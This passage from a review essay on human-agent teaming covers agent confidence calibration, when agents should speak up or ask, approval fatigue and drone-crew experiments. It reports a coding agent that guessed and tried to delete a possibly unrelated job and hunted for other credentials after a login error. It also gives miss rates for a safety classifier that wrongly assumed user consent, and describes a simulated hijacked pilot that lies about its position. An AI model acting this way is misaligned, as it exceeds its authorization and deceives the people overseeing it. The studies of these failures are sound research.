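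Hathidara then separated two abilities that a single AUROC combines: ranking tasks by difficulty, and telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. On ALFWorld, the improvement was in ranking tasks. In TextWorld, a text adventure, the agent also got better at telling attempts apart, but only in the first few steps. A person could use such an agent's confidence score to decide which tasks to hand over, but would have much less reason to rely on it as a warning that the current attempt is going wrong.

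Trained estimators need labeled outcomes, which are hard to collect and go out of date when the agent or its tools change. *Critic Experience Bank* (2026) avoids retraining by storing past actions, each with a later assessment of whether it advanced the task. Before a new action, the system retrieves similar cases and gives them to a fixed model, which estimates the chance that the action will help. Across four benchmarks, this cut calibration error by up to 53.8 percent compared with the best method that needed no training. But a language model makes these assessments, so an action it wrongly judges productive will raise confidence in similar actions later.

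### Confidence in a whole task

An agent that takes fifty steps can state its confidence in the next action or in the final result, and the two may be only weakly related. Lin and colleagues show that multiplying the confidences of the steps can give the wrong confidence in the final result, even if every step is perfectly calibrated. If two steps each succeed half the time, multiplying gives a 25 percent chance that both succeed. But the true chance is 50 percent if both depend on the same hidden fact and so succeed or fail together, and zero if one succeeds exactly when the other fails.

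Small errors in stated confidence also build up over many steps. An agent that states 95 percent confidence at each of ten independent steps implies a 60 percent chance of completing them all. If each step really succeeds 90 percent of the time, the chance is 35 percent. Dependence between steps can have the opposite effect, making the multiplied figure too low. Lin and colleagues found this on ALFWorld, where they counted a step as correct if it took the agent no further from the goal. Multiplying the steps' actual success rates gave a 49 percent chance of 20 correct steps in a row, but the true rate was 62 percent. The calculation is further complicated if agents can undo their mistakes, because a failed step need not mean a failed task.

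Asking an agent for its chance of final success avoids the multiplication, but its answers drift as the work goes on. In one experiment, Lin and colleagues had an agent search documents to answer 300 questions. Its stated chance of success was 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high by the sixth. The calibration error averaged over all the steps was 0.125, which hid both the early underconfidence and the later overconfidence. When they repeated the test with Gemini 3.1 Pro in August 2026, the newer model answered more questions correctly, but it was overconfident at every step and its overall calibration error was about twice as large.

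This drift arises partly because attempts that are going well tend to finish early, so the ones still running after many steps are mostly failing. A well-calibrated agent would lower its estimate of success as the steps add up. On ALFWorld, a simple formula that used only the number of steps taken predicted success better than the agent did, with an AUROC of 0.755 against 0.533 for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. On the document questions, where most runs were short, the step count was almost useless and Gemini's statements ranked the runs better. Counting steps is easy, so anyone who wants to display an agent's confidence can first test whether it adds information beyond the step count.

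The agent also has to say what the number refers to, such as a single step or the whole task. Late in the ALFWorld runs, the Qwen agent's confidence in its individual steps was too low, while its forecast for the whole task was too high. At the step where a run first went wrong, the agent's confidence in its action averaged 86 percent, but only one in ten of those runs went on to succeed.

Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates before, during and after work on 100 software tasks that usually required changes to several files. A second copy of the same model made the estimates. It could read the code but not run it.

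| Model | Actual success | Predicted after reviewing the finished work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models' estimates distinguished successes from failures slightly better before the work than after it, even though the models had more information afterward. With 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking solution draws attention away from how hard the problem was. Confidence usually fell during the work, unlike in Lin and colleagues' experiments. Three quarters of the way through, Claude's average estimate was 17 percent, below its true success rate. But it fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so a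 supervisor who stepped in whenever confidence dropped would have interrupted successful runs about as often as failing ones.

Telling the reviewing copy to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the solution was correct, reduced calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also roughly doubled the cost. For GPT, the instruction lowered confidence equally in good and bad solutions, and a simple correction fitted to known outcomes reduced the error further, to 0.01. For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more on the bad solutions, though the difference could be due to chance. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85 percent chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25 percent and pointed out that a later function would still leave out the new field. The fix failed, and a programmer could have used this explanation to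 decide where to look.

Other methods use the record of the whole run. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) uses the token probabilities of every step, whereas earlier methods typically used only those of the final action. King and colleagues' method needs only the text of the record. A language model splits the claim "the agent accomplished its task" into smaller claims that must all be true, such as that the reported bug is gone and that nothing else has broken. It attaches evidence from the run to each claim, estimates the probability of each claim separately and multiplies the results. With the best-performing model, calibration errors were between 0.09 and 0.13 on three benchmarks, and each estimate cost 4 to 7 cents.

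Multiplying several numbers below one always lowers the estimate, which helps when the starting point is overconfident. King and colleagues report that the method kept its advantage after they applied a standard correction for overconfidence to the estimates. The method helped less with telling successful runs from failed ones. On runs by Claude Code, a coding agent, its AUROC was 0.54, while asking the same model for a percentage gave 0.64. A team deciding which runs to inspect might prefer to ask for a percentage, even though the percentages are further from the truth.

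### What people infer from an agent's words

Most users never see a probability, so they judge from the wording. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that a language model can write in a confident tone whether or not it is competent. Steyvers and colleagues measured how much information about a model's confidence is lost when users have only its words to go on. Their 301 participants read questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from many fields, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Participants did not see the models' internal confidence, which the researchers had calculated from token probabilities.

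The 122 participants who saw the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. They were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than the models' internal confidence was. The other 179 participants saw explanations that the researchers had varied in length and in how sure they sounded. Hedged wording lowered people's confidence in the answers, and longer explanations raised it even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were more accurate and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

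The researchers chose questions across a wide range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50 to 63 percent of the time. People used to better answers would overestimate accuracy on such a set anyway, which may exaggerate the gap between model and user but would not explain the effect of length. Matching the wording to the model's confidence also worked because the confidence number was reasonably informative. If an agent's stated percentages had an AUROC of 0.50, hedges based on them would be unrelated to whether its answers were right.

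The wording of a hedge also matters. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, with or without responses from a fictional search engine based on a language model. When the responses included a first-person hedge like the one in the paper's title, participants agreed with the system less often and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. A designer who replaces a first-person hedge with an impersonal one to sound more professional may therefore lose the benefit.

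### When stated confidence improves the joint decision

The best-known experiment in favor of showing confidence comes from aviation. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested a decision aid that helped pilots detect ice on the aircraft and respond to it. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half also saw its continually updated confidence. The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They also estimated the aid's accuracy better and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response was not working.

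In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to judge from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They had help from a model that was about as accurate as they were on their own. Showing the model's confidence for each case led participants to trust it more when it was likely to be right and less when it was likely to be wrong, but it did not make their decisions more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that for decisions to improve, people also need enough knowledge that the model lacks.

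For example, suppose that in the 100 reports a person accepts the agent's answers when it states 90 percent confidence and decides the 40 cases at 60 percent herself. The agent would have got 24 of those 40 right. If she also gets 24 right, the total stays at 69, although she has relied on the agent exactly as its confidence suggested. If she gets 30 right, the total rises to 75, and if she gets 20 right, it falls to 65. Whatever her accuracy over all 100 cases, she improves the total only if she is more accurate than the agent on the cases where it is unsure. Those cases may be just as hard for her, for instance because the picture is blurred for both of them.

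The pilots could feel and see how the aircraft responded, so they had evidence beyond the aid's advice. Participants in Mercado and colleagues' experiment with unmanned vehicles also had information that the agent lacked. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reports that adding information about uncertainty to a display that already showed the agent's reasoning increased correct use of its advice by only 2 percent, but correct rejection of bad advice by 14 percent. This fits the arithmetic, since participants could use their own information to replace a bad plan. However, the studies differ in many other ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the person's extra knowledge.

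Reading an agent's stated confidence also takes time and attention. The National Academies describe one study in which showing confidence helped people take over from automation but increased their workload, and others in which workload did not rise. In a 1990 experiment by Selcon, people took longer to decide when the system's confidence was high. Endsley and Kiris found in 1994 that how a system displayed its confidence significantly affected decision time. A pilot in icing conditions may not have time to spare, but someone reviewing code usually does.

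If the benefit depends on what the person can add, the agent should state what its estimate is based on as well as the number. In the flood search, an operator who is told only "70 percent" can only accept or ignore the figure. If the agent adds that it has only one blurred picture and no plan of the building, an operator who remembers a chimney on that corner can use that knowledge. King and colleagues' method provides this kind of detail for software by marking each piece of evidence as supporting a claim, undermining it or leaving it unverified. In their example, an agent repaired a function and saw it give the right result, but gave up on running the project's full tests because a component would not install. They illustrate such reviews with case studies but do not measure whether reviewers make better decisions. Still, a programmer who reads that the full tests never ran can install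 the component and run them.

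## When should an agent speak up without being asked?

The programmer could run the missing tests only because the agent's record mentioned them. Few people would think to ask whether a component had failed to install. Researchers who study teams call asking a teammate for information "pulling" and sending it unasked "pushing". Pulling works if the person who needs a fact knows there is something to ask about, which is usually not the case with a discovery. An agent that only answers questions can confirm what its teammates already suspect, but it won't tell them about anything new. In the flood search, an operator who has never heard of the second road won't ask whether it is dry, so such an agent will film the road without telling anyone.

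An unrequested message takes the receiver's attention even when it isn't useful. Players who received announcements from the cooking agent scored no better than those whose agent was silent. An agent therefore has to choose which findings are worth sending.

### A drone crew that communicates by text

Much of the evidence on speaking up without being asked comes from a drone simulator that Nancy Cooke and her colleagues at Arizona State University developed. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes the task, in which a crew of three controls one simulated drone and photographs as many targets as it can in 40 minutes. The navigator plans the route and knows the speed and altitude limits along it. The pilot flies the drone, and the photographer sets the camera and takes the pictures. The three crew members communicate only by typed messages.

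A good photograph takes three exchanges in a fixed order, which the researchers call information, negotiation and feedback. The navigator gives the pilot the details of the next target. The pilot and photographer then agree on an altitude and airspeed that suit the camera. Finally, the photographer tells the other two whether the picture is good, so that they know whether they can move on. The researchers describe the timing of these exchanges with a ratio:

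κ = (F − I) / (F − N)

Here I is when the navigator sends the information, N is when the negotiation happens and F is when the feedback comes. Suppose the navigator sends the information at the start, the others agree on the altitude after 60 seconds, and the photographer reports a good picture after 90. The ratio is (90 − 0)/(90 − 60), or 3. If the navigator waits 50 seconds, the ratio drops to (90 − 50)/(90 − 60), or about 1.3. A higher ratio means that the information arrived further ahead of when the others needed it.

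Waiting to be asked is a problem because the drone keeps moving while the crew types. In an earlier comparison of voice and text in the same simulator, an average of 10.5 seconds passed before the recipient opened a typed message. A pilot who has to ask for the next target goes through that delay twice, once for the question and once for the answer.

### Believing that the pilot is a machine

Cooke and her colleagues first tested whether people communicate differently when they think a teammate is a machine. They recruited 23 teams of three, but hardware or software problems kept three teams from finishing. They told the navigator and photographer in ten of the remaining teams that the pilot was a computer program, and in the other ten that the pilot was a person working elsewhere. Every pilot was actually a randomly chosen participant in a separate room.

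Believing that the pilot was synthetic had little effect on the overall results. Teams that believed this averaged 256 points out of 1,000 per mission and sent 109 messages, compared with 259 points and 102 messages for the other teams. Neither difference was statistically significant. *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate* (Cooke and Myers, 2013), an early report on the project, described an impression that people ignored the supposed program and wrote to it tersely, but the final message counts don't show neglect.

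Teams that believed their pilot was a program made 696 suggestions to one another, compared with 511 in the other group, and the navigator and photographer made nearly all of them. The statistical evidence for this difference is weak, but Cooke and colleagues take it as a sign that people feel a greater need to control a machine. These participants still liked their pilot more and reported a lower workload by the last mission.

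*The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (Demir, McNeese and Cooke, 2019) reports two further differences from this experiment. Teams that thought the pilot was synthetic planned less, and they took good photographs less efficiently once they had reached a target. Demir and colleagues conclude that the belief alone made it harder for people to anticipate what their teammates needed, but the experiment gives only limited support for this. They report that the comparison teams had seen their pilot while signing consent forms, so the groups may have differed in more than what they believed. When researchers later asked the navigators and photographers with a "synthetic" pilot whether they had suspected a human, 90 percent said yes, although the question may have put the idea in their heads.

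With practice over five missions, members of both groups sent more updates about their own status. Questions about other people's status fell from 12.5 to 8.3 per mission, though that fall could be due to chance. You would expect both changes if people gradually learn what their teammates will need and send it before anyone asks.

### A program, a novice and an expert

In the next experiment, an actual program flew the drone. Researchers at the US Air Force built it on ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking, with 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. It still handled ordinary English poorly, so the participants got templates for writing to it. Ten teams had this program as their pilot, ten had a randomly assigned person with no experience, and ten had a trained experimenter who followed a script for asking the right person for the right information at the right time.

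| Average for each type of team | Program as pilot | Novice as pilot | Experimenter as pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Questions about others' status, first and last mission | 5.5 and 5.8 | 14.2 and 7.4 | 17.9 and 12.7 |
| Repeated requests for the same thing | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Team's mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Efficiency at the targets | 820 | 866 | 939 |
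| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |

Teams with the experimenter did best on all three scores, and only their mission scores improved with practice. Their odds of dealing successfully with a surprise, such as a new target in the middle of a mission, were about four times those of the novices' teams and seven times those of the program's teams. The program's teams had a slightly higher mission score than the novices' teams, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.18). The program's teams were also clearly less efficient at the targets than the novices' teams.

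Demir and colleagues say that the program's teams asked for more information than they volunteered. The table doesn't show this, since updates outnumber questions in every column, but it counts only some kinds of message. By those counts, the program's teams sent fewer updates and asked fewer questions than the other teams. The number of questions they asked also didn't fall with practice, though it was low to begin with.

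According to Demir and colleagues, the program was passive and its human partners became passive too. They call this entrainment, meaning that one member's way of communicating changes everyone else's. The program could communicate its own needs but did not work out in time what the navigator and photographer needed. This account is plausible, but the experiment can't rule out other explanations. People who must write from a template may send fewer messages whatever the pilot does. The program was also a worse pilot than the novices, which could lower efficiency by itself. In four missions it stopped responding, so the researchers had to estimate the missing scores.

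The experimenter's results suggest that a pilot can also lead a team to share more. Teams with the experimenter as pilot sent the most status updates, even though the experimenter's script consisted largely of questions. Perhaps well-timed questions taught the others what the pilot would need next. An agent that cannot tell which of its own findings matter could still help its team by asking good questions.

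Demir and colleagues also measured the rhythm of each team's messages. They noted for each minute which of the three members had written something, and then looked for minutes that matched. Suppose the navigator writes in minute 3, the pilot in minute 4 and the photographer in minute 5, and the same thing happens in minutes 13 to 15. Those three matches form a repeated sequence. The measure, called determinism, is the share of all matches that belong to such sequences:

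determinism = matches within repeated sequences / all matches

Determinism measures how much a team repeats its communication sequences, from 0 percent for never to 100 percent for perfectly. In three example teams, it was 34 percent with a novice, 47 percent with the experimenter and 52 percent with the program. Demir and colleagues argue that teams do best in the middle, where they are predictable but flexible enough to handle surprises. But the measure ignores the content of messages and counts shared silence as repetition, so part of the program team's 52 percent came from a stretch when nobody wrote anything. An agent's designers could use determinism to notice that a team has changed its habits, but they would have to read the messages to tell whether the change was good.

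People may also volunteer less information to an agent when work gets difficult. In *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, Bhatti, Demir and colleagues used the same kind of drone task to measure how often team members sent information before anyone asked. When conditions deteriorated, this unprompted sharing and trust both increased between human teammates but decreased between humans and the AI. The agent may therefore receive less information when it most needs it.

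### When is a message worth the interruption?

Sending everything is no solution. In the experiment on beliefs, teams that made more suggestions did worse at the targets, although struggling teams may simply have had more to suggest. What matters is whether a message leads to a better decision, and by how much. An agent should speak if

p × G > C

where p is the chance that the message changes what the receiver does, G is the gain if it does, and C is the cost of interrupting. All costs and gains must be in the same unit.

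Suppose a scouting robot finds a road blocked. A warning would save 20 minutes for a driver who needs that road, but it takes the driver a minute to read. If there is a 30 percent chance that the message will make the driver change route, the expected saving is 0.3 × 20 = 6 minutes, so the robot should send it. If the chance is 2 percent, the expected saving is 0.4 minutes, so the robot should only log the blockage. At 5 percent, the expected saving equals the reading time.

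How useful a piece of information is depends on the driver's plans as much as on the road. Information is useful only if the driver can act on it, so a dull fact just before a turn can be more useful than a dramatic discovery the driver can do nothing about. The drone pilot program fell short here because it had little information about what its partners were about to do.

The rule needs another term if the robot might be wrong. Let q be the chance that the road really is blocked, and suppose that an unnecessary detour wastes 5 minutes. The message is then worth p × (20q − 5(1 − q)). If p is 30 percent and q is 70 percent, the message is worth 3.75 minutes, which still justifies interrupting. If q is only 25 percent, the value drops to less than half a minute. An overconfident agent will therefore interrupt too often, even if it follows the rule exactly.

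Timing can be handled in the same way, by comparing a message now with the same message later. The agent should interrupt at once if

p × (G now − G later) > C now − C later

If the driver will reach the turn in two minutes, waiting would lose most of the benefit of speaking up, but if nobody will use the road for an hour, the robot loses nothing by waiting until the driver stops for fuel.

Researchers have used this kind of reasoning for decades in teams made up only of software. Tambe (1997), in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, found that a "cautious" team sent at least 10 to 20 times as many messages as a "balanced" team, whose members weighed the benefits and drawbacks of each message. *Modeling Communication of Collaborative Multi-Agent System under Epistemic Planning* (2019) describes a later method, ConTaCT, which cut communication by more than 60 percent while the agents performed about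 as well. It also cites a finding that agents can reduce total communication overhead by announcing their next goal to teammates unasked, presumably because the teammates no longer have to ask.

These savings don't carry over directly to people. Software agents can share a model of the task and agree in advance on what each message means. With a person, the agent has to estimate p, G and C from incomplete evidence, and how disruptive an interruption is can change from one minute to the next.

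### When is a question worth asking?

Asking a question also interrupts, so the agent can weigh it in a similar way. Macke, Mirsky and Stone (2021) work this out in *Expected Value of Communication for Planning in Ad Hoc Teamwork* for agents that join new teammates without an agreed plan. In their example, a hospital robot that fetches tools for a physician can ask which room the physician is going to, or keep watching until the physician's route makes it clear.

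The value of a question is the expected cost of the work without asking, minus the expected cost once the answer is known:

V = E[cost] − Σᵣ P(r) × E[cost | r]

Here r is a possible answer and P(r) is its probability. The robot should ask if V is greater than the penalty for asking.

A question is useful only when the physician's movements are still ambiguous and the robot's best next step depends on the answer. If both rooms need tools from the same cupboard, the robot can start walking there and leave the question for later. By the time it would ask, the physician may have turned a corner and made the question unnecessary.

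To estimate how long the ambiguity will last, Macke and colleagues calculate the expected number of steps until the teammate does something that only one of two goals could explain. If the next step leaves both goals possible with probability m, this number is

D = 1 + m × D′

where D′ is the expected number of steps remaining after that. If every step has a 50 percent chance of settling the matter, D is 2. A robot that can do nothing useful meanwhile would lose two steps by waiting. If asking costs one step, it should ask.

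Macke and colleagues tested the method in simulated workplaces with 50 workstations and five toolboxes, where one agent fetched tools for another. Each question carried a fixed time penalty, plus a further penalty for each workstation it named. When every question carried the same penalty, the method did about as well as simpler strategies. As the penalty per workstation grew, the method lost less time than any of them. It also asked 23 percent fewer questions when that penalty rose from zero to half a step.

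The simulated worker always took the best route and answered truthfully, and both agents could see the whole workplace. A physician may take a detour, misunderstand the question or be too busy to reply. Macke and colleagues also expect the method to be harder to extend to cases where the teammate starts the conversation. An agent can ask a question based on its own uncertainty, but to volunteer information it must estimate what somebody else doesn't know.

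### Language-model agents that guess instead of asking

Language models don't always ask questions when they should. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several incidents with the company's coding agent. In one, a user said "cancel my job" without naming the job. The agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. In another, the agent ran into a login error and began searching files for other credentials instead of asking for permission.

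Asking would have taken little time in both cases. If confirming the job's name takes the user 10 seconds and deleting the wrong job wastes two hours, asking is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above about 0.14 percent. The agent may have been too sure of its guess, or it may have given too much weight to finishing the task and too little to the damage it could do. The incidents don't show which, and a list of failures can't show how often agents guess when they should ask.

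Mirsky and colleagues describe similar choices outside programming, for a personal assistant that organizes a user's week. The assistant may be able to move a routine appointment without asking, but may need to check before canceling an important meeting. They point out that it also has to allow for slow replies and for actions already under way when it asks. They propose using decision rules like Macke and colleagues' to decide when the assistant should act, ask or hand back control, but they don't test this with a language model.

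### Approval fatigue

Users may stop checking requests carefully if an agent asks before every risky step, even though asking could avoid most wrong guesses. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic reports that users accept 93 percent of these requests and over time stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which it calls approval fatigue.

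Users may have approved 93 percent of the requests because most were harmless, not because they were careless. But such a high approval rate limits what the requests can achieve. If users refuse 7 percent, then p is at most 0.07. If reading a request properly takes 15 seconds, the average refusal has to prevent more than 15/0.07 seconds of damage, or about three and a half minutes, to justify the time spent on all the requests. By this measure, asking before deleting shared work is easily justified, but asking before reformatting a file is not.

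The simple rule does not account for fatigue. Each unnecessary request makes people less likely to read the next one, so p falls for every later request, including the important ones. A designer who adds a confirmation "just in case" may therefore make the existing ones less effective.

Anthropic responded by letting software make most of the decisions. In its auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without approval, since users can review and undo such edits. A separate language model checks riskier actions against the user's instructions. A quick filter first flags anything that looks suspicious, and a slower stage then reasons about the flagged actions.

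| Test | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, out of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed, out of 1,000 artificial ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the needless blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17 percent is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" code does not give permission to overwrite its history. Anthropic considers the system a clear improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all approvals, but arguably a step backward for those who read each request carefully.

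When the checker blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. It stops and turns to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. This interrupts the user less often, and each interruption is more informative, because a run of blocks suggests that the agent is stuck or has misunderstood the task. The thresholds are crude because they count every block equally, so an attempt to delete a database counts the same as a minor breach. The user may also lack the time or knowledge to help, and Mirsky and colleagues warn that passing a problem to such a person achieves little.

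### Levels of urgency, batches and summaries

Designers can also reduce interruptions by sending messages to the person by different routes, and the rule for speaking suggests which route to use for each message. The table uses invented numbers for the scouting robot. An interruption takes one minute, whether it covers one finding or several.

| Finding | Value if sent now | Lost by waiting | Delivery |
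|---|---|---|---|
| The road is blocked, and the driver turns in two minutes | 0.3 × 20 = 6 minutes | Nearly all of it | Interrupt with a sound |
| The same road is blocked, but nobody needs it for an hour | 0.3 × 20 = 6 minutes | Nothing | Show it at the next stop |
| Ten small obstacles on side tracks | 10 × 0.02 × 20 = 4 minutes | Very little | Send one summary |
| One small obstacle on a side track | 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 minutes | Very little | Log it |

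The ten small obstacles show why batching helps. None of them alone justifies an interruption, but together they are worth four minutes, and a single interruption takes only one. In practice, a longer message takes longer to read, so a batch helps only if it is short. Batching approvals for a coding agent adds another risk, because a user who approves twenty actions with one click may look at none of them. Batching findings is safer, as is batching approvals only for actions that are easy to undo.

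Urgency levels work only if the top level stays rare. If the robot uses the same sound for a blocked side track as for a collapsed bridge, the driver will learn to ignore it. Designers can check for overuse by recording what share of urgent messages change what people do. If the share is low, the agent is overestimating p and should move some of those messages to a quieter channel.

A summary leaves the agent to decide which details to drop, and it may drop the wrong ones. Small findings can also matter in combination. One log entry might note a fallen tree on the north road and another a flooded culvert on the south road. Each has little value while the other road is open, but together they mean a crew in the valley has no way out. An agent that scores each finding only when it first logs it would leave both in the log. The agent needs to rescore old entries whenever a new one arrives.

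## How does a team learn that its agent has failed or been attacked?

An agent that rescores its log entries still depends on its sensors and reasoning. If either goes wrong, its reports can be false but look the same as before. How the team finds out depends on the cause. An instrument may have failed, leaving the agent with missing or false data. The agent may have good data but misunderstand it or do the wrong thing. Or the agent may be compromised, meaning an attacker influences its behavior or messages.

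| What has gone wrong | Example from the flood search | What the agent can detect | What others can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed instrument | A drone's altimeter stops working | Often the failure itself, because readings stop or contradict another sensor | The missing value, if they have an instrument of their own |
| Wrong reasoning or action | The agent confuses two bridges and searches the wrong one | Very little, because it checks its work using the same mistaken belief | The mismatch between what they asked for and what the drone is doing |
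| Compromise | A drone leaves its route while its messages report the planned one | Sometimes a trace, such as conflicting position data, but the attacker may block the report | The real position, if they have a source the attacker doesn't control |

### Ten missions with failures

Researchers at Arizona State University tested teams in all three cases in the drone simulator. *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, by McNeese, Demir and colleagues, describes 22 teams, each with two participants as navigator and photographer. The participants believed their pilot was a computer program, but it was an experimenter in another room who imitated one, using a restricted vocabulary. Each team flew ten 40-minute missions in two sessions a week or two apart. The first mission had no failures. Every later mission had a display failure and an agent failure, each at a target chosen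 in advance, and the team had limited time to recover.

The display failures removed flight data from the photographer's or the pilot's screen. Teams could recover because members had different screens. If the pilot lost altitude and airspeed, for example, the photographer could still read them and type them into the chat. In the agent failures, the pilot misunderstood information about a target, or flew on before the photographer had taken the picture. Participants had to keep repeating the correct information or send the pilot back. Lematta (2019), in *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming*, points out that the pilot never confirmed that it had understood a message. Participants could only find out whether a correction had worked by watching what the drone did next.

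The hijacking came near the end of the last mission, when the pilot flew toward enemy territory while denying it. During training, the experimenters had shown this location to the navigator and told the navigator to report it if the drone headed there. A team succeeded if either participant noticed and wrote to an intelligence contact, who then called off the mission.

Success rates were 65 percent for display failures, 64 percent for agent failures and 41 percent (nine of 22 teams) for the hijacking. With so few teams, the true success rate for the hijacking could plausibly be anywhere from about 23 to 61 percent. The comparison is also uneven because each team faced the hijacking only once, in a mission with more targets than the others and two other failures. Even so, more than half the teams failed to report the hijacking, a danger the experimenters had warned them about.

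The rates for display and agent failures were nearly equal, but Cooke (2019), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, reports that over the missions teams got better at overcoming display failures and worse at overcoming agent failures. Demir, McNeese and colleagues, in *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams*, measured how long teams took to work out a new way of proceeding and carry it out, and found that teams again coped better with display failures. The researchers suggest that a blank screen is more obvious than odd behavior, that people needed longer to recognize the pilot's mistakes, or that they trusted the pilot too much and themselves too little.

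Too much trust probably does not explain the decline over time, because McNeese and colleagues found that average trust in the pilot fell from 4.09 to 3.54 on a five-point scale between the sessions. Participants may instead have come to expect the pilot to keep misunderstanding them, and so stopped repeating the messages that would have corrected it.

### What the teams wrote when something failed

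The researchers divided the teams into three groups by their mission scores, their efficiency at the targets and the number of failures they overcame. They also counted how often members gave information without being asked (pushing) and how often they asked for it (pulling).

| Messages per minute | No failure | Display failure | Agent failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed, strongest teams | 1.18 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
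| Pushed, weakest teams | 0.94 | 1.42 | 1.50 |
| Pulled, strongest teams | 0.81 | 1.22 | 1.63 |
| Pulled, weakest teams | 0.85 | 1.35 | 1.39 |

When something failed, all teams gave more unprompted updates and asked more questions. The weakest teams did so at about the same rate whether a display or the pilot was at fault, while the strongest teams did both even more when it was the pilot. Good teams asked more questions even though the researchers had expected them to replace questions with unprompted updates in a crisis, as all-human teams had done in earlier work. This makes sense, because a failure creates gaps in information that nobody could have anticipated.

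The total number of messages did not differ reliably between the groups, so the strongest teams did not stand out by writing more. However, part of the pattern comes from the study's design, because the groups were based partly on failures overcome, and teams could overcome most failures only by sending or requesting information.

To see whether successful teams tried more new ways of communicating, Lematta counted messages that were new to a team in content, sender or recipient, excluding routine exchanges about targets. The strongest teams sent about 46 per mission, the middle group 22 and the weakest 36. Trying new messages was therefore not enough, since the weakest teams did it more than the middle group. The differences were also statistically significant only by a lenient threshold (p = 0.053). Teams sent the most new messages in the last mission, about 45, but almost as many in the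 first, when nothing failed and the whole task was new.

Two teams in the last mission differed in how much they wrote during failures. In the stronger team, described in *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations*, every member wrote more during each failure, and the team overcame all of them, including the hijacking. The weaker team wrote more only during the display failure, the only one it overcame. Its navigator sent nothing during the agent failure, and its photographer may not have noticed the hijacking.

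The researchers also described the rhythm of the two teams' communication, but the results are confusing and harder to interpret than the navigator's silence. They call the stronger team's communication more rigid, although it repeated its message sequences less, with a determinism of 48 percent compared with the weaker team's 54 percent. *The Complex Dynamics of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2018), which also compares one strong and one weak team, calls the strong team more flexible.

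Cooke used a different measure, of how quickly a team reorganizes. A computer recorded the messages, the use of the controls and the aircraft's state throughout each mission. The researchers then calculated how varied each of these was within a moving window of time, and noted how long after a failure the pattern changed most. In teams that overcame agent failures, the controls and the aircraft reached this point quickly. In teams that overcame display failures, communication took longer to reach it. This may be because a pilot's mistake needs a prompt correction, while a blank screen requires the team to work out who should tell whom what, which takes longer. The measure doesn't distinguish helpful changes from unhelpful ones.

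### Does it help to expect failures?

If people are slow to recognize an agent's mistakes, trainers could warn them in advance. Johnson, Demir and colleagues tested this with 30 teams in the same simulator (*The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, 2021). Some teams had a training mission that showed the AI pilot's limitations, to lower their expectations and encourage them to persist. Others trained with a pilot that sent and requested information about targets earlier than usual, and the rest had ordinary training.

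Teams that had seen the pilot's limitations trusted it more steadily through the later failures, but they performed no better than teams with ordinary training. Teams that had practiced with the prompt pilot photographed targets faster and overcame more agent failures, though the researchers had expected this training to help with display failures. People don't learn what to write during a failure just by knowing that the agent will fail, but a single mission of well-timed messages seems to have given teams a habit they could use.

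Bhatti and colleagues studied 30 teams with the same three kinds of training. Their finding that people volunteer less to a failing agent is less certain than their summary suggests. In the detailed comparisons, navigators sent significantly more information to the agent, which acted as pilot, when it was failing, and the change for photographers was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). The agent never volunteered anything, because its script only allowed it to answer questions about its own role. Bhatti and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Demir and others in which teams with moderate trust in the agent recovered from its failures better than teams with very little or very much.

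### How many alarms are real?

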